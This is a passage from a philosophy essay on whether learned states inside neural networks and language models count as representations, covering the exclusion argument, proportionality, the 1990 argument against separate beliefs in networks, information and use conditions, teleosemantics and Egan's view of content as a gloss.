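The argument may exclude too much. Many physical systems can multiply two numbers, so by premise 3 multiplying is also distinct from the physical state of the chip, and the voltages already cause everything it would cause. A critic who used the argument against representations would also have to stop saying that the model answered "Paris" because of its matrix arithmetic. Kim tried to limit what the argument excludes by distinguishing the properties of large objects from abstract roles. A ten-kilogram table can break a toe although none of its particles can, so its mass still has effects of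 its own. But multiplication is a role that many physical states can play, much like pain, so Kim's distinction does not exempt it. The argument is probably flawed, but this objection does not show which premise is wrong.

### Identity, proportionality and difference-making

One could deny premise 3 and say that, in this particular model, representing France is the same thing as having a certain pattern of activation. The representation would then have all the effects of the pattern. Similarly, the temperature of a gas and the energy of its molecules are not competing explanations of why a balloon burst.

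What a state is about may depend on how it arose. Imagine a machine that has exactly the same weights as the model by pure chance. It would also answer "Paris", but on some theories its activations would not be about France or anything else, because nobody had trained it on texts about France. The activation then seems to cause the answer without its being about France making any difference. A defender can reply that training explains why the model has an activation with those effects. Content would then help explain the model's design, though perhaps not how the model produced this answer, which is the role the researcher had in mind.

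Stephen Yablo (1992), in *Mental Causation*, instead argued against the idea that the two causes compete. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his best-known example. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because it was red or because it was scarlet?

Yablo answers that the pigeon pecked because the target was red. She would have pecked at a crimson one too, so "scarlet" is too specific. He calls the redness more proportional to the effect, and says it is false that she pecked because the target was scarlet. Even if we don't accept that last claim, it would be odd to say that the redness made no difference because being scarlet was already enough. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not separate causes in the way two bullets are.

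The exact state of the chip is similarly too specific. The model would presumably have answered "Paris" even if one activation had differed in its last decimal place, but it would have answered "Rome" if it had represented Italy. So "it represented France" seems to fit the answer better than a list of every voltage. The comparison with colours is imperfect, because being scarlet guarantees being red, but if content depends on history, an activation alone doesn't guarantee that the model represents France. The physical side of the comparison would have to include the model's training as well.

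Tiehen (2011) argues in *Disproportional mental causation* that, contrary to Yablo's account, a mental state can cause an effect without being proportional to it. Suppose a woman cancels dinner because of a headache, but would have gone if the headache had been mild. "The severe headache" is more proportional to her cancelling than "the headache", but it seems wrong to deny that the headache caused her to cancel. Tiehen proposes that we stop treating mental states and their physical forms as competitors for the same effect, which would also undermine premise 2.

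Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, made the idea more precise. On their account, C makes a difference to E if two conditions hold:

- if C had occurred, E would have occurred;
- if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred.

Representing France plausibly meets both conditions for causing the answer "Paris". The chip's exact physical state meets only the first, because if the chip had not been in exactly that state, it would most likely have been in a very similar one and given the same answer. In this case the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of Kim's result.

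This result doesn't always hold. If "Paris" and "Lyon" were almost tied as the next word, a tiny rounding difference might determine which one the model produced, and then the exact physical state would make the difference. List and Menzies conclude that either level can exclude the other as a cause, or neither can, depending on the facts. This is a good feature of their account because an experiment could then show a representational explanation to be wrong.

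James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation leads to a similar reply. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward proposed, roughly, that X causes Y if changing X by an outside intervention would change Y while other relevant factors stay the same. A defender of Kim might want to test whether representing France has any effect by removing that property while keeping the full physical state, history included, the same. That test is impossible even in principle if the physical facts fix what the model represents, and Woodward concluded that we learn nothing from the failure of such a test. We should instead ask what happens when we change the representation and let its physical form change with it, which researchers can do in networks by altering activations. Causal abstraction is based on the same idea and compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler model of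 what it does.

Laura Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"*, objects that such accounts depend on which alternatives we choose to compare. If we describe Sophie's target as either red or not red, redness fits her behaviour perfectly. But if we describe it as either scarlet or cyan, scarlet fits just as well, because she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The theory gives no reason to prefer the first pair of alternatives. If we require the alternatives to cover every possible colour, a complete list of shades also qualifies, and it includes all the information in "red or not red" and more.

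Woodward later argued that proportionality permits coarse variables but doesn't require them, and that in practice we never have the full microscopic explanation. The second point is reasonable for pigeons but less convincing for a neural network, because an engineer can record every weight and activation.

Franklin-Hall's objection shows that interventionists haven't proved that the higher-level explanation is the better one, but it doesn't restore Kim's conclusion. To answer the exclusion argument, interventionists need only show that representing France is *a* cause of the model's answer. The answer would have been different if the model had represented Italy, and that remains true when the same case is described in finer detail. The objection does leave open why anyone should group physical states one way rather than another.

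### Patterns that support prediction

Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed an answer in *Real Patterns*. He printed several rectangles of dots, each with ten rows of ninety. All started from the same design of five black squares, each ten dots wide, separated by white squares of the same size. He then corrupted the designs with different amounts of random noise. With 1 per cent noise the squares are obvious, with 25 per cent they are hard to miss but ragged, and with 50 per cent nothing is left of them.

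Listing the colour of all 900 dots describes such a picture exactly and takes 900 bits. A description that begins "alternating black and white squares" and then lists the exceptions may be much shorter. By the standard formula from information theory, the exceptions take about 73 bits on average if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits if 10 per cent are wrong and 730 bits if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent they take all 900, so the description is no shorter than the list. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list. We can also leave out the exceptions and accept some mistakes. If 10 per cent of the dots are wrong, someone who knows only about the squares can still predict nine dots out of ten.

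The pattern is there whether or not anybody notices it. A critic might say that talk of representations is only a convenience for people who can't follow billions of multiplications. Convenience explains why we look for short descriptions, but not why a short description fits one picture but not pure noise. Fodor similarly argued that we have psychology as well as physics because of "the way the world is put together", and that we would still need psychology if brains were large and easy to inspect.

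Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs, and he looked for patterns in what people do. Such patterns do little to settle what a particular state inside a network is about. In the small matching network, the matching reading and the parity reading both describe the outputs without exception, so both describe real patterns. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data and that both could be real.

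*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) takes up Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel at a bird feeder, which shows what a description in terms of representations can add. A squirrel may reach the feeder by climbing the pole, jumping from a branch or running along a fence. If someone blocks one way, it tries another. A neuroscientist could explain each trip by tracing the signals from the eyes through the brain to the muscles. But the signals and movements in the jump would be very different from those in the climb, so each route would need its own explanation. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is and has the goal of getting there, one explanation covers all the trips.

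We could also use physics to predict each trip, given a complete description of the squirrel and its surroundings. But the separate predictions don't bring out that the squirrel takes different routes from different starting points to the same destination. This is a fact about the squirrel, and someone who could calculate the path of every molecule in its body would still have a reason to notice it.

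An explanation can be unified without being good. Yetman points out that "what happens, happens" covers everything but explains nothing. A unified explanation also need not involve representations. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and gravity and friction explain every case without the marble representing where the bottom is. If someone moves the bowl overnight, the marble won't roll to where the bottom was yesterday, whereas a squirrel may well run to where the feeder used to hang.

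## The 1990 argument that networks contain no separate beliefs

Critics who expect science to abandon learned representations, as it abandoned caloric, need to show that nothing inside a network behaves as representations should. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) tried to show something similar about beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, and folk psychology is our everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and his colleagues argued that if networks of a certain kind are the right models of human memory, then beliefs, as we ordinarily think of them, do not exist.

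As with caloric, a better theory would eliminate beliefs only if it contained nothing we could plausibly identify with them. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that deciding this is a judgment call.

### What we assume about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues used the name "propositional modularity" for three things that people ordinarily take for granted about beliefs.

Beliefs are separable, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but remember everything else. Beliefs are not completely separable, however. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something.

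Beliefs have meanings, and we rely on those meanings when we generalise about people. For example, we expect someone who sees a dog nearby to believe that there is a dog nearby.

Each belief also plays its own causal role, so one belief can affect what a person thinks or does while another has no effect. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he relied on.

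Older computer models of memory fit these assumptions easily. In a semantic network, a kind of model from around 1970, each stored proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts involved. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave the rest unchanged. It also makes sense to ask whether a particular search of the memory reached that node.

### Two small networks

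Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, ten of them true (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false (such as "Fish have legs"). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight digits coded the animal and eight coded the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither was in its training set.

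Everything Network A learned is in 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to the totals of the hidden and output units. None of these numbers is used for only one proposition. The first two input units are on for dogs, cats and fish, so the eight weights leading from them are used in every judgment. The units for the last two digits of the animal code are on only for dogs, but the weights leading from them are still used for all six propositions about dogs. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

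They trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would show up as one new node. They found "many and widespread" differences between A and B, but no part of B that held the extra proposition.

The published input codes show that this claim is slightly too strong. In the training set, two input units are on only for "eggs". Changing the eight weights that lead from them can make Network B classify "Fish have eggs" as false without affecting its other sixteen answers. Suitable values would give the hidden units exactly the activations they have for "Cats have gills", which is false. However, this is more like deleting a word than a belief, since it would also affect the network's answer about dogs and eggs. It also depends on an accident of the coding and gives no way to pick out any of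 the other sixteen beliefs.

Jerry Fodor suggested a further argument to Ramsey and colleagues. We treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about. Networks A and B both store that information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues thought that these networks had nothing relevant in common that could be described in terms of units and weights. This is close to Kim's worry that pain might be like jade. The problem may be less serious for activations than for weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell (2000) found that networks with different structures develop strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task.

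### A conditional conclusion

The conclusion applies only to networks that store information in a widely distributed way, whose individual hidden units don't stand for anything we could easily name, and whose makers offer them as models of psychology itself. The last condition matters because a network could instead be the wiring that implements a system of ordinary beliefs. Such a network wouldn't compete with folk psychology, just as a quantum-mechanical account of the brain wouldn't.

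Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like these networks, people do not have beliefs, but they thought it was too early to tell whether it does. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can therefore accept the conditional and conclude that such networks are the wrong models. Several objections give reasons to doubt that the networks are good models of people, but the conditional could be true even if they are not. Critics said that the toy networks would not scale up, and that Henry can learn where his keys are from one remark, without the retraining that Network A would need. Another objection, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that networks in which signals only travel forwards are too weak to explain short-term memory.

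The argument is also quite different from the redescription argument. A computer running a semantic network also does nothing but arithmetic, and one could describe its chip entirely in voltages, yet Ramsey and colleagues counted semantic networks as compatible with beliefs. They objected to how Network A arranges its information, which they had to look inside the network to find out. They said that both networks "store or represent" the information that dogs have fur, but that neither stores it as a separate item.

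Stich soon came to doubt the final step. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he argued that even if folk psychology is wrong about beliefs, we can't conclude that there are none without a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If it refers to whatever fits nearly everything we say about beliefs, a few mistakes would be enough to show that beliefs don't exist, but by that standard almost nothing in current science exists. If it refers to whatever inner state we have been talking about, however poorly we understood it, it is hard to see how beliefs could fail to exist. Stich suspected that in such cases there is no correct answer. His doubt weakens the conclusion that beliefs don't exist, but it doesn't affect what the 1990 paper reported about the networks.

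### Clark and the activation patterns

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that we should look at the network's activations instead of its weights. When a trained network receives similar inputs, its hidden units often produce similar patterns, which form clusters in activation space. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, is a standard example. Its patterns for vowels grouped together, apart from those for consonants. Clark held that such clusters are the right units for a psychological description, even if no single weight or hidden unit means anything.

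Ramsey and colleagues had already answered a simpler version of this idea. Some critics had proposed that a belief is an activation pattern, such as the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) that Network A's four hidden units produce for "Dogs have fur". But a network has only one such pattern at a time, and it lasts only while the network is processing that input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things you weren't thinking about. Other critics suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so we still can't say that one was active while another was not.

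This is a good reply about beliefs, but it doesn't apply to learned features. When we say that the small matching network represents "the first pair differs", we are describing its state on one run, and nobody expects that state to persist when the input changes. The clusters might therefore be representations without being beliefs. Stich (1994) objected more generally, in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, that Clark never explained what makes a pattern a representation. The patterns change gradually during training, and Clark didn't say when they begin to represent something or when they would misrepresent it.

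Clark also proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would still have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing that there had been a crash, but would have phoned whether or not they believed that cats have fur. This test doesn't require each belief to occupy its own part of the network.

Stich objected that the test fails when a person has a belief in reserve. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. The objection is sound against a test that checks only whether he would have reached the same conclusion without that belief. A more careful test could remove the belief about the train while keeping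 the belief about the hotel idle, as it was when he drew the conclusion. But that requires a way to change one belief without changing the other, and the two sides disagree about whether this is possible.

In a later book, Clark conceded more and denied that folk psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. If he was right, no discovery about the inside of a network could conflict with folk psychology on this point. But a robot guided by an enormous lookup table might then count as a believer, so Clark added that a believer must be able to recognise its own mistakes and have conscious experiences. Stich doubted that his cat could judge that it had misapplied a concept, yet many people in his family would insist that it has beliefs. He also thought that philosophers should find out what ordinary people assume about beliefs instead of guessing.

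### Can shared weights hold separate memories?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, challenged a different part of the argument. They took the argument to assume that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. As a counterexample, they built what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though it is spread over the network.

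Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a unit has two inputs and should output 2 for a question about dogs, coded (1, 1), and 4 for a question about cats, coded (1, −1). Weights of (1, 1) give 2 for dogs and 0 for cats, while weights of (2, −2) give 0 for dogs and 4 for cats. Adding them gives the weights (3, −1), which produce the correct output for both questions, since 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4.

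Each weight now holds part of both memories, and the network uses both weights to answer every question. Yet subtracting (2, −2) deletes the memory about cats without changing the answer about dogs, because the memory about cats contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to that answer. So two memories that share all their weights don't have to act together.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon could answer that whatever is separable in such a case is not really distributed. Nobody can remove the weight 3 without damaging both memories, and the pair (2, −2) can be removed cleanly only because it belongs to the memory about cats alone. This answer seems to depend on what we count as a part. Folk psychology makes no claims about weights, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether Henry's belief about the keys is one connection or a small adjustment to all of them.

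They have a stronger answer, which is that the trick works only because the two questions don't interfere. The propositions in Network A do. Each hidden unit adds up a contribution from the animal, a contribution from the predicate and its bias, so whatever the weights are,

total for "Dogs have fur" = total for "Dogs have paws" + total for "Cats have fur" − total for "Cats have paws".

No change to the weights between the input and hidden layers can alter the total for "Dogs have fur" without altering at least one of the other three totals. The answer for "Dogs have fur" might still change while the other three answers stay the same, because a total can change a little without pushing the output from true to false. But Network A can't store each proposition separately in those weights the way the two-weight example does.

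Egan argues that the conclusion would not follow even if connectionist theory did not use separate representations. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and Egan thinks they are right even though the complex of chemicals that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology without being a distinct item in the theory of networks. But geneticists can tell who has the sickle-cell gene and what difference it makes. A defender of beliefs in networks would need comparable evidence that one stored fact, and not another, made the difference on a given occasion.

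### Evidence that would decide it

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone discovered a hidden system of separate encoding in networks like theirs. They had no proof that such a system was impossible, but they thought their critics had to show that it was likely.

To show that a network stores the fact that dogs have fleas separately, a researcher would need to first identify the state that might store it and predict what removing that state would do. After the removal, the network should fail on differently worded questions about dogs and fleas, and on conclusions that depend on the fact, but still answer correctly that cats have fleas and dogs have paws. One could probably retrain a large network to deny that dogs have fleas without changing its other answers, but this wouldn't show that it had stored the fact separately beforehand.

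Testing for separate causal roles requires a network that can reach one conclusion by more than one route, as Clouseau can. Networks A and B are little help because they answer each question in a single pass, without drawing conclusions in steps. In a suitable network, a researcher could hold the state for the hotel fixed and disable the state for the train, then do the reverse. If the conclusion depended on the train on some runs and on the hotel on others, the two states would have the separate causal roles that folk psychology requires. If every attempt to disable one state also damaged the other, that would support the 1990 argument for that network.

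Assessing the argument about different networks, like assessing the comparison with jade, requires checking whether the state for "dogs have fur" in one network has a counterpart with the same effects in others. Researchers now look for separable units of this kind in networks with billions of weights. They might find them for some facts but not others, and the 1990 argument would then be right about part of what a network knows.

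## What an internal state must do to count as a representation

Finding a separate unit for "dogs have fur" inside a network would answer the 1990 argument about beliefs, but a researcher would still have to show that the unit represents something. Stich complained that Clark never said what makes an activation pattern a representation, and the same question arises for every learned feature. Philosophers have no agreed answer, but Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapted their three usual requirements to language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

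Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Yetman doubts that anyone can define representation, but lists four conditions that together are enough. A system S has a representation R of a feature z if:

- R carries information about z (information);
- S can exploit that information (exploitability);
- exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z (behaviour);
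- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour (role).

Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. The last three conditions are a more detailed version of what Harding calls "use". None of the four conditions refers to error.

### Information

Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The quantity is called mutual information:

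I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain X is, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose that all sixteen inputs to the small matching network are equally likely. The two values in the first pair then differ half the time, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether they differ. The value of *a* removes all of that uncertainty, so *a* carries one bit of information. The neuron h₁ carries less because it removes all the uncertainty only when it is active, which is a quarter of the time. When it is inactive, the pair is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), so there is a one-in-three chance that the values differ, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. On average, 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits remain, so h₁ carries about 0.311 bits.

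These numbers depend on which inputs the circuit receives. If the first pair were never (0, 1), h₁ in the same, unchanged circuit would be active exactly when the two values in the pair differed, and would carry all the information about whether they did.

Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because almost everything carries information about something. A wide ring in a tree trunk usually means a good growing season, so climate scientists can use tree rings to reconstruct past weather. But the tree doesn't use them that way. The old wood helps hold up the trunk, and it would do so in much the same way if the weather had been different. Mutual information is also symmetric, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke, but nobody thinks a fire represents its smoke.

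Correlations inside a working control system can also be mistaken for representations. A central pattern generator is a circuit of nerve cells that can drive walking. The activity of some of its cells may correlate with a leg's position and speed, but an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, points out that the circuit can work without explicitly representing a leg. The article suggests similar caution about artificial networks whose responses resemble those in the primate visual cortex.

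### Use

Yetman says that a system exploits the information R carries about z when its behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that suits what R is about. The definition refers to behaviour because information isn't a substance that a system can literally pick up and use. Someone who uses a map of Toronto to find a street exploits the map's information about streets, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk doesn't. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent ink supplies as long as nothing the traveller does relates to them. Yetman uses this restriction to avoid concluding that everything represents whatever it correlates with.

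The neurons h₁ and h₂ in the matching network are a harder case. Their activations together indicate both whether the two values in the first pair differ and which is larger, since only h₁ is active for (1, 0) and only h₂ for (0, 1). But the next step adds the activations, so swapping them on every input would not change any output. By Yetman's conditions, then, the two neurons together represent that the values differ but not which is larger, because the order of the pair doesn't affect the network's behavior.

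The answer is less clear for h₁ alone. h₁ perfectly indicates that x₁ is larger than x₂, and switching it off when the input pair is (1, 0) makes the network's answer wrong. One could therefore say that the network detects each order separately and then combines the results, which seems natural if we look only at what happens upstream of h₁. Yetman's conditions count against this interpretation because none of the network's behaviour relates to order. We have to decide which state is the vehicle before applying the conditions.

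### Error

Harding's third condition matters most to people who want to explain why a model fails. In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented the part of speech of "waltzes". If the state merely had an unusual cause, we could trace the cause but would have no reason to call the state a mistake.

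A theory of representation can easily make misrepresentation impossible by accident. Suppose that a state means "cat" because cats cause it. Egan observes in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that large rats on dark nights may cause it too, and we want to say that the state is then wrong. But if a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about both cats and large rats on dark nights, so it is right in both cases. The theory must also explain why the state is about the cat and not the pattern on the retina, since the cat causes the pattern and the pattern causes the state.

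The small network illustrates the difficulty. As written, it never makes a mistake, but in the electronic version a stray current might raise the voltage on the h₁ wire when the first pair is (1, 1). Then *a* would be 1 and the network would probably give the wrong answer. We could say that *a* misrepresents the pair, or that it correctly indicates "either the first pair differs or there is a stray current". No measurement of the voltages would rule out the second description.

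The network could also give a wrong answer without misrepresenting either pair, if *a* and *b* were both correct but the output neuron was faulty. Similarly, Yetman points out that a traveller who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map. For this reason Yetman rejects Nicholas Shea's view that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. That seems fair as a warning about single cases. But if nothing ever counted as a state's being wrong, we could no longer distinguish something that represents, such as a map, from something that doesn't, such as a puddle.

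### How a history could fix what counts as wrong

The most popular way to explain how a representation can be wrong appeals to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Of the two, only a failure to pump is therefore a malfunction. Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan first developed in 1984, apply the same idea to representation. A state means "cat" if its function is to indicate cats, and it is wrong when it occurs with no cat present.

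Biologists and philosophers don't always agree on what something's function is. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move past it, and most of them are flies. Suppose it snaps at a bee and gets stung. The frog made a mistake if the state that triggered its tongue means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". If the state means "frog food", whether the frog made a mistake depends on whether the bee did it any good. Egan reports that defenders of teleosemantics have at various times proposed all three meanings. Natural selection doesn't obviously favour one of them, since a state that tracked any of the three would have brought in much the same meals in the ponds where frogs evolved.

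In networks, training plays the role of natural selection. A direction in activation space often survives training because it helped reduce errors. Harding notes that functions are easier to specify in machine learning than in biology, because developers write down the objective. Developers can often check the training data too, whereas biologists can't examine what ancient frogs ate in the same detail. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, and a classifier develops a state that is active for all of them. The training gives us no reason to say that the state represents cows rather than grass, so if it is also active for a photograph of an empty field, we shouldn't be confident that it is wrong. If the set had included many empty fields and many cows on beaches, a state that tracked grass would have caused errors, and training would probably have removed it.

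But a language model has a complicated history. Its later training has different objectives from its first, and people use it for tasks nobody trained it on. It may also learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights, though Harding thinks it unclear whether this kind of learning can give a state a function. Models also compete, and the less successful ones soon fall out of use. A state might have one function from its first training and a different one from later tuning, and teleosemantics as it stands has no rule for which function determines whether the state is wrong today.

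We also can't use training history to separate two properties that always occur together. For inputs of 0 and 1, "the first pair differs" is true exactly when "the first pair contains an odd number of ones" is true, so every training example that rewards one rewards the other. If we fed the network the pair (2, 0), whose values differ but have an even sum, *a* would be 2. This looks like the distance between the two values, which is a third reading. We can learn from such tests how the network would respond to inputs outside its training, but a defender of the parity reading can say that the network was never meant to take 2 as an input.

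### Swampman and the chance copy

If a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history, two physically identical states can differ in content. Whether a patch of skin is sunburned also depends on its history. If the sun burned one patch and a lamp burned another, only the first is a sunburn, even if the two are physically identical.

Donald Davidson applied this idea to an extreme imaginary case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp. It destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write articles. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its words.

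The equivalent for networks is a file that matches a trained model's weights by chance. On a strictly historical theory, the activations it produces represent nothing. An ordinary copy, by contrast, inherits the original's functions. When a company loads its model onto a thousand chips, nobody trains each copy separately, but each has its weights because the original weights worked. Even the chance file might soon acquire functions. If someone kept it because it gave good answers, its success would help explain why it still existed.

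Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, and some philosophers take this as a reason to think that a state's present causal role fixes its content. Yetman's four conditions don't mention the past, so a chance copy of a trained model meets them as well as the original does, though Yetman leaves open how a state gets one content and not another. Egan says that a state's evolutionary function may be the wrong thing to look at when explaining how a mechanism works "in the here and now". An engineer investigating why the chance copy answered "Paris" would look for and find the same internal states as in the trained model.

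This view makes error harder to explain. If only present causes and effects matter, a state can be wrong on one occasion by departing from how it usually behaves, as with the stray current in the matching network. But the frog's state responds to bees as reliably as to flies, so its present role supports the broad content "small dark moving thing", and the frog was right about the bee. I think a defender could accept that result for frogs. It is harder to accept for a language model that reliably gets something wrong, because the more reliable the error, the stronger the case that the model's state was about something else all along.

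On either view, we can't determine content from a snapshot of the chip alone. On the historical view, the snapshot leaves out training. On the causal-role view, we also need to know how the state would change with other inputs and what would happen if the state were different. Even the amount of information that h₁ carries depends on which inputs occur. So a critic who finds no content in a list of every voltage at one moment has examined only part of what content would depend on.

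If a state's content depends on its history, the facts that determine that content may still all be physical. The training run was a physical process on other chips, and the texts were ink or stored charges before that. So someone can accept that content depends on history and also believe that it reduces to physics, but the reduction would have to cover that history as well as the chip. A sunburn is likewise physical, though it counts as a sunburn only because the sun caused it. If the historical view is right, researchers who have only a file of weights might work out everything the model would do and still not know for certain what its states were about.

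### Does the state do a job of its own?

Conditions of this kind may be too easy to meet. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat meets Harding's three conditions and apparently Yetman's four. The strip bends as the room warms, so it carries information about the temperature. The thermostat uses the bend to switch the heating on and off, and does so robustly in all sorts of weather. If someone puts a lamp under the strip, the heating will stay off in a cold room, which looks like an error.

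One can accept this and say that the strip represents the temperature in a very modest way, which is far from having a concept of warmth. Or one can say that its content is derived, meaning that it depends on the people who designed and use the device. The comparison with a neural network is not exact, because developers choose the network's objective but don't assign a job to each direction in its activation space. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a journal issue on representation in brains and AI, Raphael Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that language models have intrinsic content as well as derived content.

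William Ramsey, a co-author of the 1990 argument about beliefs, argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a representation must do a distinctive job beyond passing on an effect. When someone presses a doorbell, the current in the wire carries information that someone is at the door, the bell depends on that current, and a short circuit can ring the bell by mistake. Yet we can fully explain why the bell rings without saying that the current represents a visitor. Ramsey thinks that cognitive scientists too often call states representations when they have found only a relay or detector of this kind. Yetman quotes his later complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into a theory of whatever is "causally relevant to the processing", which he called "utterly vacuous".

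Ramsey uses maps as his model of what a representation should be like. A map is useful because the layout of its marks matches the layout of the streets. If a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle found the day after tomorrow by moving two steps around it, the circle would work in a similar way, and would be a better candidate for a representation than a single state that switches an output on. But the match in structure wouldn't settle what the circle is about, because a cycle of seven steps fits the notes of a musical scale as well as the days of the week. Egan raises this objection to all theories that rely on similarity of structure.

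Tonneau, reviewing Ramsey's book, thinks the criticism should go further. Tonneau argues that every concept of internal representation is open to question by Ramsey's own analysis, and that scientists would do better to state their findings without such concepts. That conclusion would apply to brains as much as to networks.

In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), Pohl, Walker and colleagues say that researchers who claim a neural response represents a feature try to show that the response is sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processes use it. Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer reply in *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* (2026) that the usual evidence for neural representations is not evidence for them at all, because a "causal mediator", an internal state through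 which an input affects an output, would explain and predict just as much. They think that people do have representations, but at a higher level than neurons. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence about how higher-level computations "consume" a state.

The matching network supports their case. The state *a* is sensitive to whether the first pair differs, invariant to the order of that pair and to the whole second pair, and functional, because *y* depends on it. It looks like a good representation by the standards of Pohl and colleagues. But we can predict every output by saying that the first pair affects *a* and *a* affects *y*, so calling *a* a representation adds very little.

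Suppose researchers find a state in a language model that seems to stand for France, but have checked its effect only on answers about the capital. If the state represents France, replacing it with the state for Italy should also change the model's answers about the currency before the euro, the national anthem and the neighbouring countries. A causal-mediator account predicts those changes only if it includes what the state mediates, which is the country the text is about. It then contains most of what the representational account does, and the two differ mainly on whether the state can be wrong. The causal mediator is the better hypothesis when we know of only one route from an input to an output. It becomes less convincing as the state explains more kinds of behaviour, including behaviour that researchers had not tested when they identified the state.

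Nina Poth and Annika Schuster suggest that some of the disagreement comes from using "representation" for different things. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that the AI notion differs from those in cognitive science and the philosophy of scientific models in what it implies about content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) says that deep learning models are trivially representational in the functional sense used in AI research. He is more interested in whether a whole trained model represents its target, as a scale model represents a bridge. He concludes that it does, but only as a highly idealised model, because nobody had good reason to think that its individual units and weights stand for separate parts of the target.

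However, engineers don't always use "representation" in the trivial sense, as a name for any hidden activation. Harding points out that someone who says a model failed because it mistook a noun for a verb is using the philosophers' notion, whatever they call it. A researcher who starts with the trivial sense and then explains a mistake this way is making a stronger claim, and needs evidence for it.

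### Content as a gloss

Egan takes a position between these sceptics and the defenders of representation. On her view, the vehicles are real and do the causing, but their contents are an "intentional gloss", an interpretation that scientists add.

Her account of the matching network would start with the "theory proper". This includes the mathematical function that the network computes, which is

y = | |x₁ − x₂| − |x₃ − x₄| |

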